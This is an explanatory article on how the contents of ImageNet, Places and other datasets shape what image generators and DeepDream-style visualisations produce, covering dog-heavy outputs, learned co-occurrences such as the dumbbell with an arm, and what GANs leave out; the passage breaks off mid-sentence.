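# How the Composition of Training Data Shapes What Image Generators Can Produce

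## What ImageNet and Places contain, and what a generator learns from a dataset

An image generator is a program that makes new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the program's output resembles the collection, without anyone writing rules for what a dog or a staircase looks like. What the program can draw depends on those images and on its ability to recombine what they show. The people who assemble the collection therefore have a large influence on the result, because they choose the categories to search for, the photographs to keep, the words to attach to each photograph and the filters that remove the rest.

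The training distribution is the relative frequency of every kind of image in the dataset. A concept is anything that a prompt (the user's request) can name and an image can show, such as an object, a scene, a person, or a style. A model's blind spot is a concept that exists in the world but that the model cannot draw or almost never draws.

ImageNet and Places are good collections to begin with because researchers have documented both closely, and because ImageNet sorts photographs mostly by the object in them while Places sorts them by the kind of scene. This difference became widely known through DeepDream, a 2015 Google visualisation program that drew dogs when it ran on networks trained on ImageNet and buildings when it ran on networks trained on Places. The makers of both collections wanted to test recognition, meaning whether a program can name what a photograph shows, and had little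 reason to ask what a network might draw from them.

### ImageNet

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. WordNet has around 80,000 sets of nouns, and Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them. They searched for each noun's synonyms on several image search engines, added the parent category where it helped ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right object, so they gathered over 10,000 candidates per noun on average and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort them. Workers saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and marked the pictures that contained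 the object. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes collected for "Burmese cat" than for "cat". An independent group checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

Later studies cast doubt on that figure. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that each picture's label came from the search query, and workers could only confirm or reject it. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues examined the category "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. They found striped house cats, but also small South American wild cats and many tigers. A recognition model classified 23.8% of the category's training images as tigers, and they trust that number as an estimate of the true share. A generator that learned this category exactly would produce a tiger for about one in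 four requests for a "tiger cat".

By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In machine learning, though, the name usually means only the 1,000 categories used in the 2012 edition of an annual recognition contest, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. In 2010 the organisers drew the first list at random from the categories then available and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 entries, dropping ones like "New Zealand beach" because the contest now required programs to locate the object, and a beach is hard to locate. In 2012 they replaced 90 entries with breeds of dog, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and the list has not changed since. The 2012 training set has 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300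 in each category.

The organisers of the ImageNet contest included dog breeds to test fine distinctions, such as schnauzer from dalmatian, alongside easier ones, such as lobster from kettle. The blog post *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* tells this history but gives no particular reason for choosing dogs over birds or clothes, which earlier tests of this kind had used. ImageNet already had plenty of dog categories, with 147 in its 2009 version. *Pelee* (Wang, Li and Ling, 2018), a paper on fast recognition networks, reports 150,466 training images for the 120 breeds in the contest set, or 11.7% of the total. The average breed has about 1,250 images, slightly fewer than the average for other categories. Dogs make up such a large share because they have 120 categories, while an object such as a teapot has only one.

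By contrast, only three of the 1,000 categories are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Yet when Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, marked every face in the contest's images, they found at least one in 243,198 of 1,431,093, or 17%. More images show a human face than belong to a dog category. Faces appear in 59% of images in the clothing categories and 48% of those in the musical instrument categories, but in under 2% of bird images. Over 90% of "volleyball" images include one. The list of categories badly understates what the pictures contain, but it does determine which objects people tend to appear with. A network trained on this set is given many images of people holding, wearing or playing with a labelled object, with no label for the person.

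### Places

A group at MIT built Places because networks trained on ImageNet did comparatively poorly at recognising scenes. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2014) introduced it with over 7 million labelled pictures. Most early work used Places205, a subset with about 2.5 million images in 205 categories. The group built Places in much the same way as ImageNet, but its list of categories came from an earlier project, which had gone through WordNet for words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place" and grouped them into some 900 categories. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes how the group combined each category with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", to get varied pictures from search engines. They collected about 60 million candidates and had Mechanical Turk workers check them one category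 at a time.

The categories were uneven in size, because the web has many more pictures of bedrooms than of caves. After two rounds of checking, 98 categories had over 20,000 images while 63 had fewer than 1,000. The group then trained a network on the accepted images, used it to search the rejected ones for members of the small categories, and sent the most likely matches back to the workers. This made the category sizes much more even. The final database has 10,624,928 images in 434 categories, and the group published the 365 categories with more than 4,000 images each as Places365.

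| Training set | Categories | Training images | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest set (2012) | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732–1,300 |
| Places205 | 205 | 2,448,873 | 5,000–15,000 |
| Places365-Standard | 365 | 1,803,460 | 3,068–5,000 |

*Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2017), the journal version, estimates that the 434 categories cover about 98% of the types of place a person can encounter. This figure describes the list of category names and doesn't measure how many of the world's kitchens look like the ones in the "kitchen" category.

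ImageNet uses "elevator" as the name of an object, while Places, which labels scenes, divides it into elevator door, elevator interior and elevator lobby, depending on where the photographer stands. In an average ImageNet category, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, and the surroundings are incidental. Pictures in Places have no labelled object. The "bedroom" images are full of beds, lamps and windows, at ordinary sizes and in ordinary positions, but none of those words is attached to them. The 2017 paper reports that a network trained only to name the scene still develops units that respond to particular objects. This matters a good deal for a generator, because a concept can be common in the images but absent from the category list.

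### Four kinds of generator

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two networks train together. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a training image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is a training image. Training adjusts the discriminator to make that estimate more accurate and the generator to make it less accurate. If the networks have unlimited capacity, the optimal generator reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The review *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) works through the proof and treats separately the question of whether alternating updates ever reach this optimum.

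Diffusion models are trained without an opposing network. Training mixes a random amount of noise into an image and has a network predict that noise. Once the network can do this at every noise level, it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time until the image is clean. Flow matching is a similar method in which the network learns which direction to move each noisy image to turn it into a clean one.

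Either method can produce a class-conditional model, which receives each training image along with its category label. To generate an image, the user picks a category from the same fixed list. A model trained on the ImageNet contest set has 1,000 categories, 120 of them for dogs, and the user cannot request a kitchen with a dog in it.

A text-to-image model receives a written caption instead of a label. A second network converts the caption into numbers, and the generator learns which pictures go with which numbers. Such models need images paired with text, and many have trained on LAION, a set of billions of web images and their accompanying text. The user can type any words, but whether they have an effect depends on whether the training captions used those words, or similar ones, for the right kind of pictures.

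### Why a perfect model matches its data and not the world

Call the training distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and the model's own distribution $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Maximum likelihood training looks for the parameters under which the training images are as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the training distribution, splits into two parts:

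$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(p_{\text{data}}) - D_{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the data, a measure of its variety, and does not depend on the model's parameters. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. Maximizing the left side therefore means minimizing the divergence. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states this equivalence for generative models in general. The divergence is never negative, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) notes that it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So a perfectly trained model ends at $p_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$, regardless of how often things occur in the world.

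Training pulls a generator towards the proportions in its dataset, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that dogs make up 12% of a training set but 2% of what people see in daily life (the second number is invented), and that we score models by average log-likelihood, considering only whether each picture shows a dog. A model that draws dogs 12% of the time scores $0.12 \ln 0.12 + 0.88 \ln 0.88 \approx -0.367$. A model that draws them at the lifelike rate of 2% scores $0.12 \ln 0.02 + 0.88 \ln 0.98 \approx -0.487$, which is worse, so further training would push it towards 12%.

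If $p_{\text{data}}$ means the finite list of training images, a perfectly trained model would output only those images, and generators are useful only because they stop short of that optimum. GANs and diffusion models also do not maximise the likelihood directly. A diffusion model's loss is closely related to a bound on the likelihood and has the same ideal solution. The GAN game has that solution too, but real GANs can fail to produce things that their training set contains, which is known as mode dropping. The argument describes only the target of training, and how close a given model comes to it is an empirical question.

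### Overall frequency and frequency within a prompt

From the 12% it is tempting to conclude that a generator trained on ImageNet puts dogs into everything. For a model that takes no request, the formula does predict a dog in about one picture in eight. With a request the arithmetic changes. The training distribution is a sum over categories $c$:

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

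Here $p(c)$ is the share of the category in the whole set and $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images inside it. A class-conditional model learns $p(x \mid c)$, and the user supplies $c$. If the request is "teapot", the target is the distribution of the teapot pictures. The 150,466 pictures of dogs are not part of that target, but they can still affect the result indirectly, because all categories share one set of parameters and a common category gets more of the training.

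The mix of pictures within the teapot category does affect the teapot a generator produces. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example of this effect. Nguyen and colleagues took a recognition network trained on ImageNet and used an image generator to search for the picture that most strongly activated the network's output for a category. For "table lamp" they got a complete, centred lamp, but for "school bus" they often got part of a bus at the edge of the frame. In the training set, 31% of the table lamp images showed the standard view, compared with only 2% of the school bus images. They then moved the standard views of the bus into a separate category, added altered copies to bring it to the usual 1,300 or so images, and retrained the network. The new category yielded whole buses with wheels and windows.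 This shows that the composition of a category shapes the picture even when the label is correct. It cannot show that output is proportional to frequency, because the method searches for the single strongest image instead of sampling from a distribution.

In a text-to-image model, the "category" is the set of captions that resemble the prompt. The broader the prompt, the more the output depends on the overall distribution of the training data. The prompt "a teapot" leaves the colour, the table and the light to the data, while "an animal" also leaves the species. A dataset with ImageNet's mix of pictures would favour dogs.

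### Where the data and the world part

The gap between $p_{\text{data}}$ and the world builds up in stages, and a rough formula for the images themselves is

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \propto p_{\text{world}}(x) \cdot s_{\text{photo}}(x) \cdot s_{\text{upload}}(x) \cdot s_{\text{collect}}(x)$$

where the three factors are the chances that someone photographs a sight, that the photograph goes online, and that the builders of the dataset find it and keep it. The factors multiply, so moderate preferences at each stage can add up to a large distortion, and a zero at any stage removes the sight altogether. (Even $p_{\text{world}}$ is slippery. Counting caves against bedrooms by number, by floor area or by the hours people spend in them gives three different worlds.)

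Dataset builders have little control over which photographs people take and upload. About 20% of the categories in the 2009 version of ImageNet had very few images. Deng and colleagues say this is because the web had few pictures for some nouns, such as "vespertilian bat", and because others, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to illustrate.

The way images are collected affects what a dataset contains, even when the builders follow a fixed procedure. The contest organisers gathered the images for testing up to three years after the training images, by a process meant to replicate the original one. Kisel and colleagues compared the two and found that "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set but only of kayaks in the validation set, the part that researchers normally use for testing. In "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, whereas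 the training images cover a much wider range of buildings. Canoes and planetariums had presumably changed little in the meantime, so the differences probably come from how the images were collected.

Labelling changes which requests lead to which pictures, without changing the pictures themselves. ImageNet has a category "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for focusing sunlight to start a fire, but its images show sunglasses, which also have their own category. A class-conditional model trained on these images therefore has two labels for sunglasses and none that produces the fire-starting lens. ImageNet is also limited to one label per image, although Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of validation images contain objects from several categories.

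In the last step, learning, a model may drop rare kinds of image that the data contains, and it may also combine familiar parts into something the data never showed. Because it may make such combinations, a zero in the formula is only a warning of a blind spot.

### Drawing a concept, imitating a style, copying an image

Whether a generator can "reproduce" its training data depends on which of three things the word means, and arguments often confuse them. A model draws a concept if people recognise the thing in the output as, say, a teapot, even if that particular teapot doesn't exist. It imitates a style if the output shares the look of a body of work, such as its brushwork, palette or lighting, whatever the subject. It copies an image if the output is nearly identical to a particular training picture, which researchers call memorisation.

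A model can do any of these without the others. ImageNet has no categories for styles, so users can't ask a class-conditional ImageNet model for a watercolour, although everything it draws looks like a photograph from the web. A borderline case is a generator that learned "planetarium" from the validation images. It would mostly draw the building in Buenos Aires, reproducing one real object very faithfully, possibly without copying any single photograph of it.

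Showing a generator's output to people or to a recognition network is enough to test whether it has learned a concept, but testing for copying requires a search through the training set. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues looked up the nearest training image of the same category for each synthetic picture, comparing both raw pixels and the features in eight layers of a recognition network, and found no evidence of copying. Comparing features improves on comparing pixels alone, because a slightly shifted copy can differ greatly from its original pixel by pixel. However, their result covers pictures optimised to excite a single unit, and it does not carry over to models trained directly to match the distribution of their training images.

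## 2015 to 2016: Networks trained on objects drew dogs, networks trained on places drew buildings

DeepDream began as a way to inspect classifiers, networks that take a photograph and output a score for each category on a list. A classifier passes the image through a stack of 10 to 30 layers. Units in the first layers respond to edges and corners, those in later layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last few to whole buildings or trees. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the technique in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. They kept a trained classifier fixed and changed the image.

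### How DeepDream works

The procedure starts with any photograph. The program feeds it to the classifier and reads the activations of one chosen layer, meaning how strongly each unit responds. It then calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect those activations, shifts all the pixels slightly to strengthen them, and feeds the altered picture back in. If a patch of cloud weakly activates units that respond to birds, the first pass makes the patch a little more birdlike. The units then respond more strongly, and after enough passes the patch becomes a detailed bird.

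Google released its code two weeks later, and von Steinkirch, in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, adapted it in a notebook that shows the details. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for image $x$, the program in effect climbs the gradient of

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad \nabla L(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,\nabla a_i(x)$$

The second formula creates the feedback by multiplying each unit's pull on the pixels by its current activation, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the next change. Each step changes the pixels by an average of 1.5 brightness levels on a scale of 255. The program takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, from small to large, to produce patterns at several scales.

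DeepDream's formula doesn't specify a category. The guide *Feature Visualization* explains that the same kind of search can target a single unit or category, but DeepDream strengthens a whole layer at once. Strengthening a low layer adds strokes and ornaments, while strengthening a high layer adds animals and buildings. The starting photograph matters less the longer the program runs. If the user repeatedly zooms in a little and runs it again, the photograph becomes irrelevant, and even random noise works as a starting point. Some patterns then appear far more often than others.

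### One photograph, two training sets

The classifier in Google's notebook was GoogLeNet, trained on the ImageNet contest set, which includes 120 breeds of dog. The images made with it were full of dog heads and eyes, along with birds, insects and hybrids such as a dog-fish. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a second GoogLeNet, trained on Places205, to redraw a rocky landscape in *DeepDream*, the post that accompanied the code. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, sums up the contrast as mostly dogs from ImageNet and arches and windows from Places.

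*deep dreaming with google* (2015), a post by a student at Swarthmore College, compares the ImageNet and Places networks on the same view from a dormitory window. The middle layers of the ImageNet network produced a pair of eyes on a building, and higher layers produced dogs. The Places network produced other structures there. Both networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come mainly from the training data, although the comparison uses one photograph and the student judged the output by eye.

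Google's first post also includes pictures in which horizons fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. The post credits the Places network only for some pictures that began as noise, although people often credit it for these as well. Another copy of the notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, credits it with many of the post's visuals. ImageNet also has categories for buildings and vehicles, and both appear in dreams from networks trained on it. A tower in a dream is therefore weak evidence of which training set was used, and a dog is better evidence.

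Users soon ran DeepDream with a third network, trained on CompCars, a collection of car photographs. *Deepdream/Inceptionism*, a recap by one of the technique's inventors a month after the first post, lists comparisons of all three networks and recommends training on new image sets as the way to get more out of DeepDream. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, a later blog post by Hertzmann, reproduces some of the car and place pictures and describes them as interesting but less evocative than the dogs.

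Two years later, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) made a more careful comparison. It labelled each unit by finding where in an image the unit responded most strongly and which of 1,197 hand-labelled concepts best overlapped those spots. When a network trained on Places was trained further on ImageNet, several units turned into dog detectors. When a network trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls, and two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which are common in Places categories such as "pasture" and "corral". In each case, slightly more than half of the 256 units in the layer kept their concept, and most of the others switched to one with a similar shape or texture.

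This is stronger evidence than the dreams, because the network stayed the same and only its training data and task changed. It also corrects the conclusion in *deep dreaming with google* that a network trained on buildings can't recognise animals, because the retrained network had units for cows and horses. The units' names are loose, however, since a unit needed an overlap of only just over 4% to be given one. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines the three units with the best scores for "bus" in three networks, two of them trained on Places, and finds that none meets an earlier standard for object detectors, 75% precision. A "dog detector" is a unit for which dogs are the best match, but it may also respond to many other things.

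### Why dogs and not saxophones

*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* attributes the dogs to how often the network saw them. Evans says the dreams reflect the distinctions that matter most to the network, and ImageNet training requires it to tell 120 breeds apart. Dogs make up 12% of both ImageNet's images and its categories, so ImageNet can't show which explanation is right.

Human faces are more common than dogs in the contest images. Yang and colleagues found 106 categories in which more than half of the images show a face. If only frequency mattered, DeepDream should draw people at least as often as dogs. It draws very few people, which suggests that the labels also matter, since hardly any of them name a person. The comparison is rough because a face may take up much less of a photograph than a dog would.

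Hertzmann also noticed that household objects are rare in DeepDream images, even though ImageNet has many categories for them. He suggests this may be because they have little in common visually. All birds have eyes and beaks, but a football, a saxophone and an umbrella share hardly any parts. This fits the formula above, because a unit that responds to eyes helps with hundreds of animal categories, and any dark round spot can activate it. A unit for saxophone keys helps with a few categories and needs a rarer pattern to start from.

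This is Hertzmann's guess, and he didn't test it by counting the objects in a sample of dreams or by training a network. At least three other causes could produce the same result: the number of images per type of object, the number of fine distinctions between categories, and the choice of starting photographs and layers. To separate them, one could train a network on 120 kinds of umbrella, which share their parts as dogs do. If umbrellas then filled the dreams, the effect would not be specific to animals. One could also give all the dog photographs a single label, which would remove the need to tell breeds apart without changing how often dogs appear or what parts they share.

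### The dumbbell with an arm

*Inceptionism* also describes how to generate an image of a chosen category. The program starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the network's score for a category such as "banana", while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but each dumbbell came with part of a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report how many of the training images included arms.

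The picture could have another explanation. A classifier learns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a category given an image, and an arm raises that probability whenever it is more common with dumbbells than without them. Suppose arms like these appear in 60% of dumbbell photographs and 10% of all others (both figures are invented). An arm's presence then multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by 6, while its absence multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, about 0.44. A search for the highest score will therefore add an arm every time, whereas a generator that had learned the distribution of dumbbell photographs would draw one 60% of the time.

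The same reasoning applies to every DeepDream picture. Nobody trained these classifiers to generate images, and a classifier can do its job without learning what a whole object looks like. Evans points out that a network could tell zebras from horses by the stripes alone. Recognisable animals are therefore surprising, and their presence is good evidence that something in the training data taught the network their parts. Proportions and absences are much harder to interpret. DeepDream's many dogs don't show that a generator trained on ImageNet would produce too many dogs, and the lack of saxophones doesn't show that it couldn't produce them.

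The dumbbell is still a good example of learned co-occurrence, though. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how the picture for "swimming trunks" changed as a classifier trained. It showed people against a blue ocean early on, and came to show the garment only after about 300,000 training steps. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports ImageNet classifiers that label a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird" with high confidence. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018), a classifier tested on edited photographs usually scored the familiar surroundings without the object higher than the object without its surroundings, for pairs such as skateboards and people.

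Newer models have a milder form of the problem. *SpurLens* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on 100 ImageNet categories, using possible cues that GPT-4 suggested. For dumbbells, recognition rates differed by 6 to 13 percentage points depending on whether the image included something like a kettlebell, a yoga block or floor tiles. Those are the largest gaps among 32 candidate cues, so chance probably inflates them somewhat.

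### An ImageNet generator searched for scenes

DeepDream changes pixels directly, which easily yields patterns that strongly activate a unit but don't resemble anything. Nguyen and colleagues, whose school bus experiment showed how the mix of views within a category shapes a picture, avoided this by searching only among images that a generator could produce.

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. It learns to rebuild an ImageNet photograph from a code, which consists of the 4,096 activations the photograph produces in the sixth of a classifier's eight layers. It never receives a category label. Training combines three losses. The first compares pixels, but used alone it gives blurry pictures, because the code doesn't fix the exact position of every detail and the generator averages over the possible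 positions. The second compares features, but many unnatural images would also have matching features. The third comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN, and penalises images that look unreal.

With the generator finished, Nguyen and colleagues chose a unit $h$ in a classifier $\Phi$ and looked for the code that excited it most:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\big)$$

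Here $y$ is the code, $G(y)$ is the picture the generator draws from it, and $\Phi_h(G(y))$ is the unit's activation when the classifier receives that picture. The last term, with $\lambda = 0.005$, mildly penalizes codes of large magnitude. They also confined each number in the code to a range based on the values that real photographs produce, which improved the pictures considerably. Each step works back through the classifier and then the generator to compute how the activation depends on the code, and changes only the code.

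The classifier $\Phi$ can be a different network from the one that supplied the codes. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a network trained on Places205, and the generator, which had trained only on ImageNet photographs, drew convincing scenes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the follow-up paper by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), lists ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas among the results, and adds alleys and hotel rooms from an improved version. Jail cells are the weakest example of a scene outside the generator's training data, since ImageNet has a "prison" category.

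Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator makes every picture look good regardless of the unit. They trained three classifiers, each on the 1,000 ImageNet categories plus 1,000 altered versions of them. For the altered versions, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator drew cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered categories. The pictures therefore reflect what the classifier has learned, and the generator can draw things quite unlike its own training images.

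This makes the Places result harder to interpret. The classifier that guided the search was itself trained on scenes, so much of the information about how a ballroom is arranged may have come from there. The experiment shows that an ImageNet generator can draw a ballroom when another network steers it through 4,096 numbers. It doesn't show whether the generator would ever do so unaided, and this generator has no natural way to produce the random samples needed to find out.

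The method also tends to find one composition per category. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports that for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the method repeatedly returned the same close-up of a flower against green, while real photographs of the plant vary much more. Nguyen and colleagues chose by eye the settings that gave the best pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited its unit and how recognisable it was. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) used similar ImageNet-trained generators and reports the same problem. Its picture for "loudspeaker" excited the unit more than any ImageNet photograph did, but contained features of loudspeakers without a realistic loudspeaker.

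### Actions and faces

The generator made decent pictures with a classifier for 101 human actions, trained on frames from 13,320 videos, but they were less sharp than the scenes. Nguyen and colleagues had two explanations, which could both be true. The first was that the action classifier's architecture was a heavily modified version of that of the network that had supplied the codes, while the Places classifier's was nearly identical to it. The second was that ImageNet centres on objects and the videos on people doing things.

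They had some evidence for the first explanation. When they kept ImageNet as the training set and changed only the architecture, to GoogLeNet and then to the much deeper ResNet, the pictures got worse as the architecture became less similar to the original. A different architecture is therefore enough to lower the quality, although the greater depth may itself have hampered the search. Content could still be a second cause. They didn't report the direct test, which would be to train the original architecture on the action frames and see whether the pictures became as sharp as the scenes.

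A concept can be common in the training images and still come out poorly. The generator drew human and animal faces badly when the search targeted units in the middle of the classifier, even though ImageNet has many examples of both. The reason may be that viewers notice a misplaced eye more quickly than a misplaced lamp, or that the codes lose the exact arrangement of features that a face depends on.

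### Scenes that no label names

The generator's task helps explain its success with Places. It had to rebuild the entire photograph, including the walls, floor and lights around a pool table, whereas a classifier can ignore them. ImageNet has no "hotel room" category, but it has many photographs taken indoors. The labelled object fills only about a third of the average image, so the list of categories leaves out most of what the generator trained on.

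Networks trained only on the scene labels in Places also learn to detect objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found detectors for 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units in one late layer of such a network. The aeroplane unit also detected aeroplanes in ImageNet photographs, which were not in the network's training data.

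*Plug & Play Generative Networks* went beyond both lists by steering the generator with a captioning network, so that a request could be a sentence. It produced a red car and a blue car but failed on "people" and "giraffe", which the paper attributes to their not being categories in ImageNet, the generator's training set. But the same experiment produced reasonable pictures for "woman", "tarmac" and "silhouette", which aren't ImageNet categories either, so a missing category can't be the whole reason for the failures. The captioning network may have contributed, since it gave high scores to some unrecognisable images, and so may the use of captions of 10 to 15 words, which can contain conflicting requirements. The training photographs may also simply contain very few giraffes. Checking that would mean searching the images themselves, because a giraffe in the background of a zebra photograph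 has no label.

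## 2016 to 2019: What GANs left out of the images they were trained on

Researchers could generate thousands of random samples from a GAN and compare them with its training set, which they couldn't do with DeepDream or the searches by Nguyen and colleagues. This let them measure how often a GAN produced something that its training photographs contain. Some common objects almost never appeared in the samples.

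### All 1,000 categories at once

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a GAN on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest set at 128 × 128 pixels, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. A standard GAN of the time learned fairly natural colours and textures but no objects. Their improved version drew things that resembled animals, with fur, eyes and noses, but joined the parts wrongly. A year earlier, DeepDream had drawn much the same parts using a classifier trained on the same photographs.

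GANs tend to produce less variety than their training data contains, so Salimans and colleagues expected a dataset with many categories to cause trouble. In the worst case, the generator makes the same image every time. The discriminator processes each image separately, so it can't detect when the generated images are too alike. Salimans and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the discriminator a measure of how similar each image is to the others in its batch.

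Two years later, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN that could generate whole animals. It has two to four times as many parameters as earlier models and trains on eight times as many images per step. BigGAN raised the best Inception score on ImageNet from 52.5 to 166.5, compared with 233 for real photographs. This score, which Salimans and colleagues had introduced, is computed by running an ImageNet classifier on the generated images. It is high when the classifier assigns each image a label with high probability and the labels vary across the whole set. It doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a category, so a generator that produced only one perfect picture per label would score very well.

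BigGAN was much better at generating dogs than crowds or human faces in arbitrary positions. Brock and colleagues suggested that this was because dogs make up a large part of the training set, and because a dog's appearance is mostly texture, whereas a crowd has structure that spans the whole picture. They added that people are more sensitive to the details of faces. They didn't run an experiment to separate these causes, but the contents of ImageNet suggest that frequency isn't the full explanation. More of the ImageNet contest images contain faces than dogs, and a single breed has no more photographs than a typical category of object, so any benefit from frequency must come from the parameters that all the breeds share. Texture and structure seem to explain the results for faces better than frequency does, though both explanations could apply to crowds.

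Partly trained BigGANs also showed what Brock and colleagues call class leakage, in which an image of one category has properties of another. This happens because all categories share some of the model's parameters.

The published samples make BigGAN look less varied than it is. During training, its random inputs come from a normal distribution. When generating images, Brock and colleagues often redrew any input value whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, a method they call the truncation trick. Lowering the threshold gives cleaner pictures that look more alike, and as it approaches zero, almost all the variety disappears. A user can therefore make a trained model omit unusual images without changing the data or the parameters.

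Li, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *BigDatasetGAN*, later had an annotator outline the objects in BigGAN's samples. The annotator could recognise at least one image in all but 3 of the 1,000 categories, and Li and colleagues left 8 categories out of one test because BigGAN modelled them poorly. BigGAN had therefore learned something about nearly every category, but its images within those categories were simpler than the real photographs. The annotated samples contained an average of 1.15 labelled objects, compared with 1.91 in the photographs. Part of this difference may be because the annotator skipped low-quality images, which may have included many with several objects.

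### More images, and a shorter list of categories

Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images with 18,000 labels. They kept only the 8,500 most common labels, which left 292 million images. Dropping more than half of the labels removed under 3% of the images, but users of the resulting model can't request any of the dropped categories.

The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. On JFT, doubling the network's width reduced the FID from 23.48 to 13.75, whereas the same change hadn't helped on ImageNet. Evidently, a larger model can help when the dataset is larger and more varied. Training on JFT also stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, while on ImageNet it tended to collapse. But real JFT images scored 1.94, so a wide gap remained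 even with over 200 times as many training images as ImageNet has. (These FIDs use a classifier trained on JFT and aren't comparable with FIDs for ImageNet.) The scores cover all kinds of images together, so they don't show whether images of crowds improved.

Truncation also affected results on the two datasets differently. On ImageNet, the strongest truncation tended to give the highest Inception scores, but on JFT a moderate amount was best. Brock and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the images within each JFT category vary more and often contain several objects at different sizes. A single typical picture therefore represents such a category poorly.

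### One subject at a time

Other GANs of the period were each trained on a single subject. Progressive GAN and StyleGAN learned to generate bedrooms or churches from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene or object, and StyleGAN also learned to generate faces from a set of portraits called FFHQ. Software had rotated, scaled and cropped each portrait so that the eyes and mouth were always in about the same place.

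This alignment removes much of what made faces hard for BigGAN. The generator no longer has to learn where a face can be, how large it is or how it relates to twenty others, so it can use more of its capacity for skin, hair and expression. StyleGAN produced convincing portraits, but because these sets also leave out every other category, comparing it with BigGAN can't show how much of the improvement came from alignment. A generator trained on centred portraits also produces centred portraits, and a user can't get it to put a face at the edge of a crowd.

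LSUN's bedroom and church datasets each have one subject but no fixed layout. Their images also contain unlabelled lamps, curtains, cars and passers-by, so they are useful for finding what a generator leaves out.

### Counting the objects in bedrooms and churches

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training photographs. They ran both sets through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, and measured the area each class covers. If curtains cover less of the generated bedrooms than of the real ones, the generator draws too few curtains or draws them too small.

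They summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

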